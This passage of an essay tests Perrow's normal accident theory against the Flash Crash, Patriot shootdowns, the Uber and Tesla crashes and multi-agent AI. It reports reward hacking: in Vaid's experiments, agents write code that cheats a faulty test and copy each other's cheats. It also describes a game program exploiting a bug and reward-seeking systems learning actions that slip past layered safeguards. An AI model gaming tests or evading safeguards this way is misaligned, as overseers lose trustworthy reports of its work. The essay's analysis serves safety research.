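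The manipulation case against Navinder Sarao is a more serious challenge. In 2015 American authorities charged Sarao with spoofing the E-Mini market on many days, including 6 May 2010. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. Sarao's program placed large sell orders, which made it look as if prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016. If his orders caused the crash, the crash would fail Perrow's test, because deliberate wrongdoing would explain it.

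Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle what caused the crash. He had used similar methods on other days without a crash, and on 6 May his program stopped a few minutes before the market reached its lowest point. Aldrich and his co-authors concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' explanation fitted the data better. His orders may still have made an unsettled market more fragile. Chilton wrote in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", and this still seems the best reading.

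The asset manager is arguably also to blame, because it imprudently chose an algorithm with no price limit after handling an earlier sale more carefully. But the crash also depended on other firms' holdings, data checks and risk limits, so it is hard to call it a foreseeable result of one firm's choice. The Flash Crash is therefore a better example of a normal accident than the 2008 financial crisis, which Perrow refused to call one.

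### How far the comparison with AI goes

According to Min and Borch, most trading algorithms still follow human-written instructions, although machine learning is spreading. In one way this makes the crash more worrying, because if simple, readable programs can surprise everyone when they interact, making each AI system easier to interpret will not be enough to prevent such surprises. But the crash cannot show whether opaque, learned systems behave worse. They might respond less predictably, or they might detect an absurd price that a crude rule would miss.

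The damage was also unusually easy to reverse. Most prices recovered within the hour, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Quick recoveries in markets don't show that AI is safe in settings where the first error, such as a missile strike or a wrong dose of medicine, does lasting harm.

Above all, the exchange could stop everyone trading the E-Mini at once. Trading pauses on the New York Stock Exchange, by contrast, had no calming effect, and after that exchange had technical problems, many orders moved to its rival Nasdaq and overloaded it. A halt seems to work best when it covers all the places where trading can continue. The SEC drew much the same lesson in June 2010, when it approved a rule to stop trading in a share across all American markets for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

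Scharre and Maas describe a "flash war" in which opposing automated weapons set each other off. No authority could halt both armies the way an exchange can halt trading, and a side that paused alone might expose itself to attack. Scharre also doubts that high-reliability practices would help much, because they depend on people who can step in during an operation, and nobody can do so once a fully autonomous weapon is running. The flash war remains a thought experiment, and the Flash Crash supports only the claim that automated systems can escalate quickly without anyone intending it.

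### Are AI systems coupled in this way?

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added AI to Perrow's chart. They placed the AI of the time near universities, as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected future AI to move towards nuclear plants on the chart as developers connected models to each other and to physical equipment. Their example was a language model that controls a self-driving car. They suggested that asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling, though people may learn to press "yes" without reading.

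Bianchi and colleagues also added two factors to Perrow's. The first is availability, since few organisations can build a reactor but almost anyone can run an AI model. The second is incompleteness, meaning that AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Both affect risk, but neither makes an accident a normal accident. Availability lets failures start in many more places, and incompleteness makes a part unreliable, which on its own produces a component failure.

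Their claim about loose coupling quickly became outdated. Companies now run groups of AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and these agents often build on one another's work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list cascading failures, in which one agent's error passes to others that reinforce it, among the main dangers. They give the example of a personnel agent that handles new employees and has to coordinate with agents that grant computer access and set up pay. A mistake at the first step could travel down such a chain. The report is a guide to finding these risks and doesn't measure how often such chains fail.

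The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns of failures that no single organisation's controls can address, especially on the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. This resembles the paradox that Min and Borch found in markets, except that there may be no equivalent of an exchange that can halt activity.

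Experiments show that at least one kind of failure spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. Agents could fail the test honestly, report it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer it expected. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

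Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when honest agents gave no warning, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

Copying explains only part of this. Each network had 191 agents whose behaviour was not fixed in advance, so 11% is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats must have had another source. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did with an empty record. The spread also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus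 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better than the review, but their timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it already had. Vaid suggests holding back the "accepted" label until code has also passed hidden tests, which would restore some slack to the system.

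These results are evidence of coupling, since what one agent did soon affected the next. They are weaker evidence of how tight the coupling was, because the agents worked in rounds and an operator could have removed the cheat between them. They are not evidence of interactive complexity. In the Flash Crash, a selling rule, small holdings, late data and cautious risk controls combined to cause what none of them would have caused alone. In Vaid's networks, the same violation appeared in one agent after another, all running the same model and facing the same faulty test. That is closer to a common-mode failure with some imitation. The automatic check added a second fault by marking bad code as accepted, which encouraged other agents to copy it, but this sequence is easy to follow in the record.

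## Do AI failures fit Perrow's definition?

Perrow's definition of a normal accident is narrow. Several failures must interact in a way nobody foresaw, and in the purest case nobody does anything seriously wrong. Many of the failures that writers cite when applying the theory to AI meet only part of this definition. Some critics trace them to known faults or to a single part that nobody understood. Others think good engineering could have prevented them. It is also doubtful whether anyone can measure interactive complexity and tight coupling, the two properties Perrow's theory relies on, and whether harm caused by a system pursuing a goal is an accident in his sense.

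### Faults that people already knew about

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. These three friendly-fire incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

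Scharre and Maas both read the shootdowns as normal accidents. The system was hard for its operators to understand, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that they overlook causes that were years old and well known.

Ding, a political scientist, blames the way the American military buys software. The military usually follows the waterfall model, in which officials settle the requirements before a contractor designs, builds and tests the product in sequence. The soldiers who will use it try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. He argues that this produces confusing controls, leaves weaknesses undiscovered and makes known ones hard to fix. The army put an early Patriot control panel into service even though, according to John Hawley, a psychologist who tested it for the army, an insect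 landing on it could change the settings.

The Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises, and pilots dreaded flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. Tests had also shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, as it did with the Tornado. Scharre himself reported that nobody corrected this problem or included it in the operators' training. If the designers knew of the failure, it wasn't a normal accident.

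An older case supports Ding more clearly. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software made the tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it.

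The F/A-18C shootdown is the best reply for Perrow's side. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. The false track came from the interaction between radars rather than a fault in any one of them. Ding accepts that this case fits Perrow best and that developers would have struggled to find the problem. The two Patriot shootdowns, though they happened within two weeks, therefore probably belong in different categories.

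Ding's evidence also has a gap. His main cases are three sets of accidents with waterfall software and one success with software built in close contact with its users, which the air force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But if the waterfall model is the military's usual method, the military must also have used it to build many systems that never had a serious accident. Ding also allows that procurement may be why armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. If so, his theory adds an earlier cause to Perrow's account without replacing it.

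### One opaque part, or many interacting ones?

Maas counts opacity as a source of normal accidents. But when a model misreads an unfamiliar image, the model may be the only part that failed, even though it can be very hard to tell why it failed.

Downer's category of epistemic accidents suits many such failures better. An epistemic accident results from a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, the Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant disappeared through the hole and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

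Engineers had good reasons to think this could not happen. They expected fatigue cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and they expected straps in the aircraft's skin to stop any tear before it became dangerous. Boeing had pressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without producing a major crack. But that section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, flew in salty air and had badly bonded metal sheets. Salt water seeped between the sheets, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack.

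In Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident, the kind that careful testing and inspection should in principle prevent. Downer argues it was as unforeseeable as any normal accident, because no test reproduces the world completely.

A normal accident depends on a coincidence, so it is unlikely to happen again in the same way, and engineers learn little from it about valves or warning lights. An epistemic accident is likely to recur, because everything built on the same false belief shares the weakness, but investigators can learn much more from it. The industry changed its approach to metal fatigue after Aloha, and Downer wrote in 2010 that there had been no other incident like it. He expects epistemic accidents wherever a technology is new, even if it is neither complex nor tightly coupled.

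Much AI fits this description. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, describes a model built to advise on whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk because they had done better in the data, but this was because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model's advice could have repeated the error with one asthmatic patient after another, without any cascade or coincidence of failures.

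This makes incident reports more valuable than Perrow's theory implies, but only while their lessons still apply. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials partly because they would lose decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails. AI developers replace their models far more often, and what they learn about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next.

However, an opaque part can also belong to a complex system. The self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was one such system. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

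The car's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second, as designed, in case of a false alarm. At 39 miles an hour, the car covered about 57 feet (17 metres) in that second. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard once a crash was imminent, and had disabled the manufacturer's own emergency brakes. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Police calculated that the car would have missed Herzberg if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet.

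The classification error was one step in this sequence and might not have killed anyone by itself. Macrae's scheme, which he bases on this one crash and calls provisional, separates structural causes, taken from Perrow, from epistemic ones, taken from Downer. He finds both in the crash, along with organisational, technological and cultural causes. The crash still fails Perrow's strict test, because Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and its operators regularly met pedestrians crossing where they weren't supposed to.

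The crash also points to a risk in Ding's preference for frequent revision. Uber could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, so a programming mistake could reach them quickly. Ding recommends early testing with users, not careless release, but rapid updates can tighten coupling if nothing stops a faulty one from being released.

### Can good engineering prevent accidents?

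Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI can avoid catastrophic errors if they work together as a high-reliability organisation. The AI should watch for anomalies and near misses, combine varied models, and send each problem to the person best able to handle it. He opposes deploying AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable.

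Dietterich's example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events, where it helped them catch 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all alarms. Dietterich thinks careful procedures, such as a human check of every alarm, could still make this use reliable. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, would have no time to check. The two cases differ in slack, the spare time available to catch errors. Dietterich's view is therefore close to that of Perrow, who also wanted society to give up technologies that it could not make safe.

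Dietterich would also let AI monitor the human team for overconfidence or complacency and halt operations when it finds them. Perrow's warning about safeguards applies here, because a false alarm could stop the work when stopping is dangerous. Dietterich does not say how to avoid this.

System safety, the approach associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, offers a more direct answer to Perrow. It treats an accident as a failure to control a whole system, including its users, managers and regulators. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with her claim that high reliability "is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A system can do harm even when every part works as specified. Engineers should therefore begin with hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, and design constraints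 that prevent them. If engineers can prevent a hazard, they don't need to foresee every sequence of failures that might lead to it.

In 2016, for instance, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the system was not designed to recognise such a crossing and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests either enabling the car to detect crossing lorries or limiting automated driving to places where a missed one cannot cause a crash. According to Macrae, a nearly identical fatal accident happened in 2019, whereas a normal accident should not repeat so closely.

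Dobbe also says that a controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes safety, the power to act, the ability to observe the system, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Uber's arrangements fell short on all four. The company had limited emergency braking to make the ride smoother, so the car could not act in time. The operator got no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Macrae explains that the software assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a marked crossing.

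Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further and call it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island result from inherently unforeseeable interactions. They argue that the hazards were well known and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bonds. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues see similar habits in AI companies, such as treating good benchmark scores as proof of safety or giving safety reviewers no power to stop a release.

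Hindsight weakens this argument, as Perrow said of the warnings before Three Mile Island. A collection of disasters leaves out similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Kroll and colleagues think organisations can reduce risk but never eliminate it.

Their most encouraging example is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep large internet services running. The budget is the amount of failure the engineers agree to accept, and they can delay new features once the service has used it up. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. This works because outages are common enough to count and minor enough to survive, so a company can't budget for catastrophes in the same way.

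Opacity limits system safety too. A controller needs an accurate model of what it controls, and the operators of an opaque AI system lack one. Dobbe conceded in 2022 that engineers had no workable, scalable way to build safety constraints into learned systems, so some constraints have to come from outside those systems. Setting such constraints is feasible for a car that drives itself only on certain roads, but much harder for an AI agent that people can give almost any task, because its designers cannot list the dangerous states in advance.

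### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Without an agreed measure of complexity or coupling, a writer can call any system complex and tightly coupled after a disaster. Even careful readers of Perrow disagree about simple cases. Downer calls assembly lines tightly coupled because one failure stops the whole line, but Perrow classed them as loosely coupled. Maas thought many AI applications were more tightly coupled than a reactor, while Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI of 2023 near universities, which Perrow classed as loosely coupled.

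In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Williams and Yampolskiy tried to turn Perrow's chart into a rating scale for AI applications. An analyst rates the coupling around the AI and the complexity of its interactions, and a table converts the two ratings into a low, medium, high or catastrophic risk of a system accident. Separate ratings cover the damage an accident could do and whether people could intervene in time.

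They tried the scale on a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016. The results are odd:

| What the AI controls | Coupling | Complexity | System accident risk | Worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba's movement | Medium | Moderate | Medium | About $200 |
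| HAL's life support | High | Moderate | High | Four lives and $10 billion |
| Tay's posts | High | High | Catastrophic | Loss of reputation |

Tay, a chatbot, scores worse than HAL, a computer that can cut off a crew's air. This isn't quite a contradiction, because the risk column is meant to reflect structure and not the number of deaths, but it makes "catastrophic" a misleading label. The separate rating for potential damage doesn't correct this, since it gives HAL's life support and Tay's posts the same low score. Analysts who use a scoring sheet can also miss a path to harm. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that a robot vacuum cleaner did more harm than they had thought possible when it caught a sleeping woman's hair and paramedics had to free her.

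Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the difference between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", since a process that baffles a novice may seem simple to an expert. Perrow defined complexity partly by what operators can see and understand, so it should vary with the operators. Researchers could still measure it by planting faults in a simulator and timing how long trained staff take to find them. For coupling, they could compare the time between an AI's output and its effect with the time people need to correct it. Williams and Yampolskiy already ask analysts to estimate that delay and how easily someone could correct a failure, and these two estimates are the most useful parts of their scheme.

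To test the theory, raters would have to score systems without knowing their accident records. Wolf and Berniker's work on chemical plants suggests measurement is possible, but Williams and Yampolskiy offer only worked examples, one of them fictional.

People use the theory loosely. Maas cites a page of Perrow's 1984 book in connection with the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, though they happened in 1986 and 2003. Bianchi and colleagues present Chernobyl as confirmation of the theory, although Perrow said it was not a system accident. Kroll and colleagues use the same disaster to illustrate haste, the unfair blaming of operators, and harm from parts that worked as intended. Perrow wasn't always strict either. Downer points out that he included accidents caused by a faulty cargo door on the DC-10 airliner, though a single part caused them. A list of famous disasters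 is therefore poor evidence for the theory, although these mistakes don't refute it.

### What if the harm has a purpose?

Perrow's accidents are coincidences, but AI can do harm more systematically, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour its designers did not want. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a video-game-playing program from 2018 that found a bug that raised its score without any progress in the game.

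If training taught a model to produce what its grader rewarded, even where users wanted something else, every copy of the model would share that tendency. The same harm could then appear wherever people used the model, and this would not require a coincidence.

Safeguards work differently against behaviour like this. If three independent barriers each miss 1% of random faults, only one fault in a million gets past all three. But if a system can keep trying, and training rewards whatever succeeds, it may learn to produce the rare action that all three miss, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Slack alone won't solve the problem, since a delay also gives the system time for more attempts. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend treating AI that can pursue goals in this way as a weak human adversary, which is advice from computer security rather than accident theory.

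Some people who worry about AI object to the word "accident" because they think it excuses developers who should have known better. They argue that failing to predict exactly how a system would go wrong is no defence. Defenders of the word reply that it means only that nobody intended the harm. A careless driver can be to blame for an accident, and the commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island blamed many people. The defenders are right about ordinary usage, but the critics have a point about Perrow's term. "Normal accident" implies that better conduct would not have been enough to prevent the harm, and a developer who knows that training encourages reward-seeking can hardly claim that when the system seeks reward.

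Perrow's theory is more useful for explaining what happens next. Even if the behaviour is regular, someone has to notice, understand and stop it, and the monitors, alarms and staff they rely on can fail together. At Uber, several near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement, reportedly went unreviewed for days. A manager warned that the company was running more cars than its staff could learn from. Macrae concludes that companies should operate AI only as fast as they can understand what it is doing. That limit matters even more with a reward-seeking system, because the next round of training can reinforce successes that no one has reviewed.
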